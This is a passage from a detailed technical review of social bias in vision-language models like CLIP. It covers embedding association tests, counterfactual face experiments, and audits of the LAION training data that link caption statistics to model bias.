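A model can also treat one group as the default. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) had CLIP choose between "a photo of a person" and labels that named a race or ethnicity. It chose "person" for 47.9% of White people and for at most 5.0% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. This gap fits CLIP's difficulty recognising White faces as White. CLIP also ranked "person" above the gender labels more often for men than for women. Using blended faces, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) found in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* that CLIP tends to label multiracial people by their minority parentage, as the American "one-drop rule" did.

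The same two researchers tested nationality in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022). They used the same 597 portraits as Birhane and colleagues, which come from the Chicago Face Database and show volunteers recruited in the United States. One test, taken from psychology, compared in-group words, such as "we" and "ourselves", with out-group words, such as "they" and "themselves". In CLIP, White faces were closer to the in-group words than Asian faces ($d=0.46$) and Latino faces (0.45) were, but there was no difference between White and Black faces (−0.01). In SLIP, a similar model trained on 15 million image-text pairs, Latino faces were closer to the in-group words than White faces were (−0.49). The abstract reports the finding for all three comparison groups, which is broader than these results support, since only the gap between White and Asian faces appeared in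 CLIP, SLIP and a third model, BLIP.

The results for single phrases were stronger. In CLIP, "A photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" was much closer to Asian and Latino faces than to White ones, with effect sizes of −1.19 and −1.41, but only slightly closer to Black faces (−0.22). "A photo of someone who is patriotic" was closer to White faces in all nine comparisons across the three models, and eight of these differences were statistically significant.

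A third phrase, "a photo of someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally", lay closer to the other groups than to White faces in CLIP and BLIP, by as much as −3.10 for Black faces in BLIP. (The study divides by the spread within groups, so values beyond 2 are possible.) Wolfe and Caliskan compare this with a human survey in which people saw White Americans as less egalitarian. A simpler explanation is that the phrase contains the word "races", which captions may use mostly for pictures of people who are not white. Wolfe and Caliskan did not test a phrase about someone who treats people of all races *badly*, which would help to separate the two explanations.

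None of these phrases describes anyone as an American. The most direct evidence comes from BLIP, which can answer questions. When asked "Is this person an American?", it answered yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people.

Wolfe and Caliskan argue that population numbers alone don't explain the association. When they used CLIP to rank faces by how well each matched "someone who lives in" a given state, the results tracked the census closely, with a correlation of 0.90 for Black people. But the rankings contained more Asian and Black faces, and fewer White ones, than the states' populations would predict. This difference only weakly supports their argument because they had balanced the pool of faces to be a quarter from each of the four groups. A model that ignored race would return about 25% of each group for every state, far more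 than the Asian share of almost any state's population.

### Different biases in images and text

CLIP's two encoders can have different associations. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran six standard tests on each encoder separately. The image encoder associated men with careers and women with family. The text encoder's clearest biases concerned race and gender in science. Its gender-science result reversed the usual stereotype, with male terms closer to the liberal arts and female terms closer to science. The same test on the image encoder showed a small, statistically non-significant effect in the usual direction. The direction also differs in MMBias, where Mexican people come out more favourably than Arab people in pictures (−0.92) but slightly less favourably in text (0.24).

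Part of this mismatch may come from the materials. A set of photographs and a list of words never represent a group in quite the same way, and the race test on iGPT reversed direction when only the pictures changed. CLIP's training also gives the encoders some freedom to differ, because the loss compares pictures with captions, never two pictures or two captions with each other. A text-only test therefore measures similarities that CLIP wasn't directly trained to get right, and the text-only and image-only results don't reliably predict the cross-modal one. For Hindus and Buddhists in MMBias, both single-modality effects are near zero, while the cross-modal effect is −0.52. The cross-modal test is the one to use for finding out how CLIP will label or retrieve photographs. The mismatch also complicates attempts to remove a bias, because a correction that works for one encoder may not work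 for the other.

### The gap between image and text vectors

Image and text embeddings tend to occupy different parts of CLIP's shared space, so even a matching image and text can have a cosine of only 0.2 or 0.3. This gap mostly leaves the effect size $d$ unchanged, even in tests that use both images and text. Like Boisnard's political scores, an image's association score splits into a part that is the same for every image and a part specific to that image. The shared part can change whether a score is positive or negative, which made Boisnard's counts hard to compare. But it shifts both groups' means by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation alone, so it has no effect on $d$. This no longer holds if a tester mixes modalities within a comparison, for example by representing one group with photographs and the other with names.

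### Choosing the words and pictures

The choice of materials is a more serious weakness. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that other prompts would sometimes give different results. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) warns that the word-embedding test may systematically overestimate bias.

Caliskan and colleagues had little room to pick words that would produce a striking result, because they used lists that psychologists had chosen long before anyone tested a model. Researchers had to make more choices of their own in later studies. Steed and Caliskan had to find pictures for abstract words. Wolfe and Caliskan expanded three in-group words to eight, including "familiar", "similar" and "here", because the statistical test needs more items than the test given to people. They took the "a photo of" format from CLIP's developers but still had to choose the phrase that follows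 it. Repeating a test with several sets of pictures and several wordings would show how much the result depends on them, which a permutation test on one set can't do.

### A human test applied to a model

In the human test, the 32 students are a sample of people, and a low $p$-value suggests that other people would respond similarly. In the model version, the "subjects" are words, so, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, neither $p$ nor $d$ means what it does in psychology. A low $p$-value suggests that the result would hold for similar words or pictures in the same model, but does not show that it would hold in a different model, even one trained by the same method. The flower result of $d = 1.50$ does not mean that GloVe associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than the students did.

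The word "implicit" also loses its usual meaning when applied to CLIP. Psychologists use it for associations that may differ from what a person openly says, and CLIP has no stated opinions to compare with its embeddings. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the word test mixes explicit and implicit bias even as a measure of the people who wrote the text, because their writing contains both their open opinions and their unspoken associations. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) found that language models' associations resembled human ones in structure but differed in content, direction and strength, which is a reason not to assume that a model's associations match people's.

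The main defence of embedding association tests is that they keep finding biases that psychologists had already found in people. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which compares 131 models, calls the tests valuable for this reason. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) go further and argue that human-like attitudes in language-based models point to shared mechanisms, though they note that few studies had used such models to predict people's attitudes accurately. Finding biases in the same direction in models and people is weak support for shared mechanisms, because a model could learn the same associations from text in a very different way.

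For an auditor, an association between Muslims and "terrorist" in a search engine is objectionable whether or not it works like a human prejudice. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) makes the more modest claim that comparing embeddings can uncover associations that are hard to measure through particular tasks. The tests are therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but the link between a large effect size $d$ and skewed search results needs separate evidence.

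Other evidence also suggests that the scores measure something outside the test. Caliskan and colleagues used a similar formula to give 50 occupations a gender score, then compared the scores with the percentage of women in each job in the United States. The correlation was 0.90, which would be very unlikely if the scores were mostly an accident of the word lists. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied 43 CLIP models and found that the more widely people share a bias about faces, the more strongly the models reflect it. An unlucky choice of pictures is much less likely to produce that pattern than a single large effect size.

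## Changing one attribute of a face at a time

An embedding association test can show that a model scores two sets of photographs differently, but not why. In ordinary photographs, such as those in FairFace and MMBias, the groups may also differ in pose, expression, lighting, clothing and setting. Researchers can avoid this problem by making counterfactual images, which differ only in one attribute, such as perceived race.

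### What else differs between photographs

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured how much a photograph reveals about gender apart from the person's looks. They trained classifiers to guess the perceived gender of people in four photo datasets that researchers use to test for gender bias. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, and those given only the background, with the person blacked out, were right 58% to 66% of the time.

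The researchers then altered the pictures slightly and repeated searches such as "a photo of a doctor". In one CLIP model, masking 10% of the objects changed MaxSkew by an average of 16.6%. A weak background blur changed it by 43% in one image collection and by 5% to 14% in the other three. With SigLIP, the blur replaced nine of the top ten results for "a photo of an unkind person".

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests often measure a model's response to these other features rather than gender bias, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their measure gives the size of each change but not its direction, so the backgrounds could have inflated the bias or hidden some of it. A blur could also change search results even if women and men appeared in identical settings. The better evidence for their conclusion is that features which predicted gender more accurately tended to cause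 larger changes, with a correlation of 0.54 across the CLIP-style models.

Confounding of this kind can change which bias a study reports. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that classify faces by gender. On portraits of African and Scandinavian members of parliament, the programs made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so the researchers could not use these portraits to separate the effect of hair length from that of skin colour. On synthetic faces that varied these attributes independently, they traced errors to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not to skin colour.

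Tests on ordinary photographs are still useful, because people using a search engine see the combined effect of faces and surroundings. Tests on counterfactual images measure only what the face contributes.

### Making matched faces

The most detailed experiment of this kind on CLIP uses synthetic faces from Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. Their image generator turns a list of numbers, $z$, into a picture of a face. They sampled 100,000 faces, labelled them by race and gender with a classifier, and found the flat boundary that best separated the lists for one label from the rest. If $n$ is the direction at right angles to that boundary, then

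$$z'=z+\alpha n$$

produces a similar face that looks more like the chosen group as $\alpha$ grows. From each of 100 starting points, called seeds, they made six faces: a woman and a man who looked Asian, Black or White. They then varied each face's age, expression, lighting and pose. Nine people rated each image on several attributes to check the edits.

Editing one attribute of a face can also change another. If $m$ is the direction for smiling, moving along $n$ changes the smile by an amount proportional to $\alpha\,m\cdot n$, which is zero only when the two directions are at right angles. A generator trained on photographs in which women smiled more than men could therefore widen the smile whenever it made a face look more female. Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose method Liang's team extended, adjusted the directions to reduce such overlaps and used human ratings to account for those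 that remained.

### Smiles, age and judgements of character

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested one of OpenAI's CLIP models on 18,000 of these images, 30 versions of each of 600 faces. They took their adjectives from two psychological theories of how people judge strangers. One theory uses warmth ("friendly", "honest") and competence ("intelligent", "efficient"). The other uses agency (power and status), beliefs (from progressive to conservative) and communion (similar to warmth). Agency, beliefs and communion each had separate adjectives for their two ends, which made eight scales in total.

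For a face $x$ and an adjective $d$, the score is

$$\Delta(x,d)=\operatorname{mean}_{t}\left[\cos(x,t_d)-\cos(x,t_\varnothing)\right]$$

where $t_d$ is a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person", $t_\varnothing$ is the same phrase without the adjective, and the mean covers four phrasings. The subtraction is needed because even "a photo of a person" matched Asian women better, and Black men worse, than the other groups.

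The researchers compared pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and measured how much the scores changed. Changing the seed within the same group had the largest effect, larger than changing the race or gender of a face from the same seed. Expression had a larger effect than age. The effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly ($p=0.06$). Overall, race, gender and age had effects comparable in size to those of expression, lighting and pose. This ranking depends partly on the range of each attribute, since a milder set of smiles and frowns would have reduced the measured effect of expression.

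The comparison also counts any change in a score, whether or not it makes the person look better. Scores for opposite adjectives rose and fell together when the lighting changed (average correlation 0.93) and when the head turned (0.79). As a frown became a smile, however, the scores for high and low agency moved in almost exactly opposite directions (correlation −0.99). Expression therefore affects which adjectives fit a face, while lighting mostly affects how well adjectives fit in general.

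The results for Black women were the most unusual. When frowning, they had the lowest scores of the six groups on seven of the eight scales. With the broadest smile, they had the highest score for competence. Their warmth scores fell from youth to middle age and then rose, while those of White women rose and then fell. Competence scores fell with age for Black women and less steeply for White women, but stayed roughly level for men.

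The seven scales on which frowning Black women scored lowest include negative communion, with words such as "dishonest" and "threatening", so these extremes are not simply a negative stereotype. Compared with the neutral phrase, almost any adjective fitted these faces less well. Subtracting each face's score for unflattering words from its score for flattering ones would cancel this general shift and show more clearly how CLIP associates these women with good or bad character.

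Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 38,744 photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from a similar collection, UTKFace. The groups overlapped more, and the age patterns for Black women did not appear. The researchers attribute this to uncontrolled expression, lighting and pose, and write that demographic biases were "no longer apparent" in ordinary photographs. Their averages contradict that broader claim, because the effect size between Asian and Black faces was 0.68 in the synthetic images, 0.64 in FairFace and 0.60 in UTKFace.

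The finer pattern by age disappeared. Uncontrolled variation may have hidden it, but random variation should partly average out over thousands of photographs. Alternatively, the generator may age Black women's faces unrealistically, creating a pattern that real faces lack. The results for smiling can't be checked this way because neither photograph collection has labels for expression.

### Crossing race, gender and other attributes

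Separate averages for women and for Black people would have hidden the results for Black women. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, built a much larger image dataset to study such combinations. They wrote captions such as "a photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations and gave them to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Changing one word of a caption usually changes the whole picture. To prevent this, they used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the generator's record of which words influence which parts of the image. Some changes require altering more of the image than others, so they made 100 versions of each set of images, varying how much of this record the images shared, and kept the best.

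Each set shows one occupation and crosses two kinds of attribute. A race-and-gender set has 12 images, one for each combination of six races and two genders. Other sets cross gender or race with five physical descriptions: skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed. Filtering reduced 5.4 million generated images to 170,832, in 13,824 sets covering 158 occupations.

Balance in each attribute separately doesn't guarantee balance in their combinations. Suppose a search returns 12 doctors, six women and six men, with two people from each of six racial groups. Separate audits of gender and race would show perfect balance, even if both Black doctors were men and both Asian doctors were women.

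In the actual test, CLIP returned slightly more women than men for "doctor", but no Black women. This result is a good illustration but weak evidence of bias, because a random draw of 12 images from 12 equally large groups would miss any particular group about 35% of the time. Averages over many occupations are more informative. In CLIP, gender skew was nearly twice as large for images of Indian people as for images of Latino people.

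The short lists also make MaxSkew hard to interpret. For race and gender together, CLIP averaged 1.02 on a sample of the occupations, about what a random draw of 12 images would give. But a random draw is a lenient standard, because a model that ignored race and gender would tend to rank the near-identical pictures of one scene together, return all 12 groups and score close to zero. ALIP, another CLIP-style model, averaged 1.40, which is clearer evidence of bias.

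### Editing only the face in real photographs

Newer image editors let researchers start from a real photograph. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They used Google's Nano Banana Pro to edit each face into ten versions, one for each combination of five races and two genders, and told it to keep the clothes, pose, expression and background. They tested five generative models on the resulting 480 images: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2.

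In one task, a model was given two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to have the higher income. The four models with reported results usually chose men over women, and they chose White men often and Black women rarely. The favoured group won 88% to 93% of the comparisons, averaged over all pairs of groups, depending on the model. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions, the models favoured women, but by smaller margins.

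However, the prompt told the models to approximate how people might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. The results therefore show which stereotypes the models can reproduce on request, but they don't show which ones the models would apply unprompted.

In another task, which had no such instruction, the models saw one photograph and picked a salary bracket from the person's appearance. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer every time, but the other four put men in higher brackets than women, and mostly put White people above other groups. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women, while Qwen favoured men.

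Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on these edited images with its answers on VisBias, a benchmark of ordinary photographs. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, its salary answers about Black people differed from the overall pattern about five times as much on the ordinary photographs as on the edited images. Its education answers about Black people differed about twice as much on the edited images. Surroundings can apparently strengthen or mask the effect of a face, although the two collections also show different people.

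In the last task, three of the models each acted as a hiring manager and recommended salaries for 24,000 combinations of a portrait and a short biography. Across all occupations combined, race had a statistically significant effect only for Llama, and gender had none for any model. Chen and colleagues point out that effects in opposite directions can cancel out, and Gemini did show race effects for cooks, nurses and teachers. GPT-5 produced one significant result in 18 tests on individual occupations, about what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that disparities persist under strict control is well supported for guesses based on a face alone, but much less so for recommendations that also draw on a biography.

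### What the image generators add

Image generators also learn from web pictures, so the test images they make can contain stereotypes. Howard and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion gave most computer programmers glasses and made most security guards look overweight. Such patterns do little harm if they affect every group equally, but some did not. For "football player", the generator drew American football for White, Black and Latino people and soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people, so changing the race in the caption could also change the sport. The researchers dropped religion from the project, partly because the generator distinguished religions mainly by race.

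The researchers removed many faulty images with automatic filters. In a hand-checked sample, the share of images that matched their captions rose from 90.8% to 97.5% after the last filter. But two of the filters relied on CLIP, one of the models under test. The first discarded a whole set if any image had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with its caption, and the screening removed 87% of the race-and-gender sets. If bias makes CLIP give a low score to a correct image of "a Black female chief executive", the filter may remove the images that would reveal that bias.

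Liang and colleagues relied more on people, who selected the seeds and rated the finished faces, but they still derived the race and gender directions from a classifier's labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided such labels because a classifier's biases could affect the images. Human raters also miss some unintended differences. In the images that Hausladen's team used, Asian faces had the lightest backgrounds and White faces the darkest. The team corrected a brightness difference that accompanied smiling but left the background differences for future work.

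Starting from real photographs limits the problem, because most of the picture is not generated. Chen and colleagues measured an average change of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. Expression changed unintentionally in about 12% of images, but removing those images hardly altered the ranking of groups in the question about asking for directions. They also checked whether a female face on a man's body, or the reverse, caused the gender gap in the salary brackets. The gap persisted when face and body matched, though it was smaller (0.112, compared with 0.148 when they did not match).

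The choice of editor is a bigger concern. The team remade a quarter of the images with an OpenAI editor and checked whether the race and gender gaps in three models' answers about salary and education kept the same direction. In five of these 12 comparisons, the direction matched in only half of the occupations, no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected with only two photographs per occupation, but the direction of a gap in a single occupation needs checking with more than one editor.

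### Varying race alone

Even with a perfect image editor, researchers would still disagree about what it means to vary race while holding everything else fixed. People perceive race from skin, facial features, hair and sometimes clothing, and someone has to decide which of these belong to race and which count as "everything else".

These studies also differ in whether they treat hair as part of gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues varied hair length separately from gender, while Hausladen and colleagues treated differences in hair and beards between their male and female faces as part of gender. A model that responds only to long hair would show no gender effect in the first design but could show a large one in the second. Chen and colleagues kept clothing fixed but let hair change where the edited face would otherwise look implausible.

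Holding more features fixed doesn't always give a better answer. Hirota and colleagues warn of "over-adjustment", in which removing everything that correlates with a group also removes real information about the group. If a model associates low competence with a hairstyle common among Black women, a test that gives every woman the same hair will miss this association, which would still affect Black women who wear that style.

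These experiments are best read as varying appearance, not race itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues say this explicitly about synthetic faces, which have no identity, only attributes that viewers perceive, much as people see the Venus de Milo as female. Howard and colleagues note that not everyone regards race and gender as discrete categories. Chen and colleagues present their results as disparities under one editing procedure, not as a strict measurement of what race or gender alone causes.

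## What the training data associate with groups of people

CLIP learned its associations about people from captioned pictures on the web, so researchers have searched such pictures for the source of its stereotypes. Because OpenAI has kept the training data for its CLIP models private, most of this research examines LAION-400M, a public collection used to train several OpenCLIP models.

### From co-occurrence to closeness

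Words end up close to a kind of picture in CLIP's shared space if they accompany it more often than chance would produce. The usual measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. If $p(x,y)$ is the probability of drawing image $x$ together with caption $y$ from the training data, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities of drawing each of them at all, then

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

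PMI is zero when the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, build on a proof that CLIP's training loss, for very large batches, reaches its minimum when

$$t\cos(x,y)=\text{PMI}(x,y)+\text{constant}$$

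where $t$ is the learned scale. The constant cancels when one caption is compared with two images:

$$t\left[\cos(x_1,y)-\cos(x_2,y)\right]=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x_1)}{p(y\mid x_2)}$$

Suppose the caption "a nurse at work" is four times as likely to accompany a picture of a woman as an otherwise identical picture of a man. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with a scale of 100, the caption's cosine similarity to the woman's picture should ideally be about 0.014 higher than to the man's. In zero-shot classification, this gap makes the caption's probability relative to a label that suits both pictures equally four times as high for the woman's picture. An ideally trained CLIP would reproduce the ratio in its data without exaggerating it.

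Most images appear in the data only once, with one caption, so CLIP can't learn a separate probability for each. It has to rely on features that many pictures share, including perceived gender and skin tone. Real models also fall short of the ideal because, as Uesaka and colleagues point out, training may not find the best solution, and the cosine between two single vectors is too simple to match every PMI value.

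Doubling the number of men in the data would not change the ideal gap between women and men for any caption, as long as captions described each man as before. Equal numbers of women and men also don't guarantee that CLIP treats them equally. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) describes a test on photographs balanced by gender, in which the gap in CLIP's accuracy between women and men followed each gender's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the setting.

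### Early audits of LAION

LAION-400M pairs images with their alt text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to images for people who use screen readers. Its makers took the pairs from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021, and kept those whose CLIP image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched the dataset soon after its release and found that words such as "Asian", "Nigerian" and "aunty" returned images from pornographic sites.

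The researchers also examined the captions directly, to check that the search tool wasn't solely responsible for the results. Of the 37,769 captions with "Latina", 28% had at least one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex" and "hot", in the caption or the web address. The share was 34% for "desi", a term for South Asians, and 16% for "nun". These figures may be too high, because "hot" would match "photo" if the search counted parts of words. The researchers also didn't compare these captions with captions about other groups.

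Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, later ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its larger successor, LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the first set and 0.344% of the second, a relative increase of about 15%. They report a more cautious figure of nearly 12%, which compares the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals. LAION-2B-en also used a lower similarity threshold, 0.28, and this looser filter may explain the increase better than the dataset's larger size does. Some captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures, so a filter that examined only images would have kept them.

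Birhane and colleagues (2024) used portraits of people in grey T-shirts to compare models trained on the two collections. According to Girrbach and colleagues, training on the larger collection raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones. The Mozilla Foundation's announcement of the study, *Scaling Generative AI Datasets Disproportionately Scales Racist Outputs* (2024), therefore overgeneralises when it opens by claiming that larger datasets make this label more likely for people of colour.

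These audits found hostile text in the data, but they did not measure which groups of people appeared in the pictures beside it.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues filled this gap by labelling the people in LAION-400M. They started with the 376 million pairs still available in September 2022 and used YOLO11, an object detector, to draw a box around each person. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

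Three generative vision-language models first classified 3 million boxes by perceived gender as female, male, mixed or unclear. A SigLIP classifier was then trained on 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with the agreement rule relaxed for the rare "mixed" category. This classifier labelled the whole collection. It was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes, but these came from the same selection and were therefore mostly easy cases. On two datasets with human labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

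To train a classifier for perceived race and ethnicity, the researchers searched captions for country names and terms such as "Arab" or "Latina", and took a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino category, so the classifier learned "Latino" from the small minority of people in that category whom all three models labeled Latino.

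About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people account for about 28%, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. Among pictures of people whose captions name a country, the United States and India are the most common, with about 600,000 each, while countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest. A smaller web collection, CC12M, had a similar mix of people.

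Girrbach and colleagues write that CLIP treats men as the default because its training data contain more men than women. The PMI result is a reason to doubt this, because group size cancels out in an ideal model. CLIP might instead match "a person" with men because captions mention gender less often when the subject is a man, but the larger number of men doesn't by itself show that captions differ in this way.

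### Crime words and sentiment

To find out whose pictures accompany talk of crime, the researchers searched the captions for 63 words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "fraud". They set aside pictures with mixed or unclear labels and compared each group's share of the remaining pictures with its share of the whole collection:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ among pictures with crime words}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ among all pictures}}-1$$

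| Perceived group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

Suppose 550 of every 1,000 pictures with a clear race label show White people, 140 show Black people and 30 show Middle Eastern people. The first two numbers are close to the dataset's, and the third is an assumption. Of 1,000 such pictures with crime words, about 429 would then show White people (550 × 0.78), 211 Black people (140 × 1.51) and 92 Middle Eastern people (30 × 3.06). White people would still be the largest group, but the Middle Eastern share would have tripled.

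The changes can also be compared without knowing the size of any group. Crime words are about 3.9 times as common in captions for Middle Eastern people as in captions for White people (3.06 / 0.78), and about 1.9 times as common in captions for Black people as in those for White people. The PMI between a group and crime words is $\ln(1+\Delta_g)$, which gives 1.12 for Middle Eastern people and −0.25 for White people. If a model learned exactly this difference, its cosine gap would be about 0.014, as in the nurse example. The pattern fits Hamidieh and colleagues' search audit, in which OpenCLIP's strongest link between a group and a crime word was between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist".

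A caption can contain a crime word even if the person in the picture committed no crime. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "homicide", which also suit pictures of police officers, lawyers and victims, and "battery", which often has nothing to do with crime. The numbers are therefore limited evidence of how websites portray each group. This matters less for CLIP, because it is trained to match a face with its caption whatever the person's role in the story.

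The race labels are a more serious concern. The classifier agreed with human annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring about the overall error rate but less so about small groups. In the example above, mislabelling 2% of the 550 White people as Middle Eastern would add 11 people to a group of 30.

Such errors may also depend on the kind of picture. The researchers found their Middle Eastern examples by using captions with words such as "Iraq" and "Syria", so the classifier may have learned to associate military clothing or the look of a news photograph with the Middle Eastern label. It would then apply that label too often to the pictures most likely to have crime words in their captions. Having people check the labels on the crime-word pictures would show how much of the 206% comes from this.

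The researchers also scored the captions' sentiment with VADER, a program based on lists of positive and negative words. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those for men and 21% of those for women were negative. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any racial group, at 40%. However, a hate-speech classifier flagged more captions for women than for men. It was designed partly to detect hatred of women, and much of what it flagged was pornographic. The more positive average sentiment for women therefore doesn't mean that they are treated better in the captions.

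### Topics tied to each group

To find broader themes, Girrbach and colleagues used another generative model, InternVL3-8B, to describe each person in the collection. They trained 24 sparse autoencoders on embeddings of these descriptions and matched the resulting features to a list of 2,392 topics. They calculated the PMI between each group and each topic. The table lists some of the highest-ranked topics.

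| Perceived race or ethnicity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, American football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | anime and comics, video games, martial arts | anime and comics, Chinese culture, school |
| Latino | bull riding, luxury cars, soccer | off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
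| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, ageing | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

The researchers see the weapons and markets as a narrow picture of the Middle East and Southeast Asia. They also argue that general topics such as health, ageing and flowers show White people as the default. However, PMI favours distinctive topics, even rare ones, so kabaddi, a South Asian team sport, can rank high without appearing in many pictures of South Asian people.

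Some topics are artifacts of the matching method. "Java (programming language)" came up for Southeast Asian people because of the Indonesian island, and "desserts" for Middle Eastern men probably comes from deserts. "Curling" for Black women may refer to hair rather than the sport.

These topics summarise descriptions written by another model, which may have its own stereotypes, so they give a rough account of what the pictures show. CLIP never saw the descriptions in training. Crime words appeared in at most 0.3% of them, but about twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for White people. The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether this difference came from the pictures or from the model that described them.

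### From captions to the model

The main purpose of the labels was to test whether associations in the data predict associations in a trained model. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from an earlier study of online images. They kept the 2,261 that appeared in at least 100 LAION captions. Among the pictures captioned with each word that showed only women or only men, they calculated the share that showed women.

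They then measured how much closer the word lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men in an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, using a standardised difference like the effect size in an embedding association test. Each word became one point on a graph, with its gender imbalance in the data on one axis and its gender bias in the model on the other. They fitted a straight line through the points and calculated

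$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (m_c-\hat m_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c-\bar m)^2}$$

where $m_c$ is the model's bias for word $c$, $\hat m_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar m$ is the average bias over all words. $R^2$ is 1 if the line predicts every word exactly and 0 if it does no better than the average.

The result depended on the pictures used to represent women and men. $R^2$ was 0.57 with the synthetic faces from Hausladen and colleagues' experiment, 0.64 with photographs from the human-labelled Phase dataset, and 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M. The synthetic faces may have given the lowest value because they leave out the clothes and settings that CLIP also associates with gender. The same labelling process supplied the LAION test pictures and the gender shares in the data, so shared errors may have raised the 0.71 somewhat. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

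The researchers also generated 100 pictures for each word with two versions of Stable Diffusion and measured bias as the share of women in the pictures. $R^2$ was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

From these results, they conclude that direct co-occurrence in the data linearly explains 60–70% of gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The percentage refers to differences between words. For example, if the model links "sailor" with men more strongly than it links "client" with men, the captions usually show the same difference. Balancing the captions would not necessarily remove 60–70% of the bias.

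$R^2$ also does not measure whether a model exaggerates what it learned. If CLIP doubled every imbalance in its data, the points would still lie on a straight line and $R^2$ would be 1. $R^2$ would still be 1 if CLIP also moved every word towards men by the same amount.

The test also shows only a correlation. Statistics from LAION-400M predicted bias in the Stable Diffusion models about as well as in CLIP, even though the Stable Diffusion models were trained on subsets of a different collection, LAION-5B. The researchers expected the two collections to be similar, which would explain the result, but it also means that a good fit doesn't identify which captions a model learned its bias from. Captions are still the most plausible cause, since CLIP learns by matching them to images and the theory predicts this kind of relationship. A direct test would retrain the model on altered data, such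 as a rebalanced version.

The training data predict the model's bias much less well for charged words alone. In a separate analysis of 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, every crime word except "felony" leaned towards men in both the data and the model, but the correlation between the size of the imbalance in the data and the size of the model's bias was low.

The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White. The 206% figure for Middle Eastern people therefore describes the training data, and researchers have not yet shown how much of that pattern a model learns.

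### What the fit leaves unexplained

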